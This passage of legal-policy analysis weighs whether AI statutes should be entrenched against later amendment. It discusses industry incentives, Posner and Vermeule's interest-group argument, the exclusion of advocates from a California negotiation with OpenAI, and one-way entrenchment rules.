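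A company that expects the next legislature to tighten AI rules benefits if the current law is hard to change, and it may accept tougher duties in that law to get this protection. If it expects looser rules, the protection costs it money. When the duties are expensive, a large developer can also benefit because it has already hired the staff to meet them and a new competitor has not.

Posner and Vermeule doubt that entrenchment increases the power of interest groups overall. A group may pay more for a law that lasts, but it then has less reason to keep lobbying, and these effects may balance out over time. This argument is less convincing for AI, because a protected clause would leave thresholds and test methods to an authority, and companies would still have plenty to lobby about. Entrenchment would also bind the legislature, which could otherwise correct a bad bargain.

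Those who negotiate the first law can also leave others out. According to LAist, John Bennett, the critic of the joint California measure, complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI without the other child and consumer advocates who had been working with legislators on stricter laws. With an ordinary statute, groups left out of the first negotiation can try again the following year.

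A one-way rule removes much of the industry's advantage, since an ordinary majority could still tighten the law. Companies would keep some advantage, because they could argue that a stricter rule weakens the law in some respect and demand the slower procedure. A one-way rule also treats the two sides differently, and companies could fairly ask why 175 members may add a duty at once but must wait to remove it. The best answer is that a mistaken repeal can do permanent harm, but this applies only to duties that guard against such harm, and only if a mistaken duty does not itself do permanent harm.
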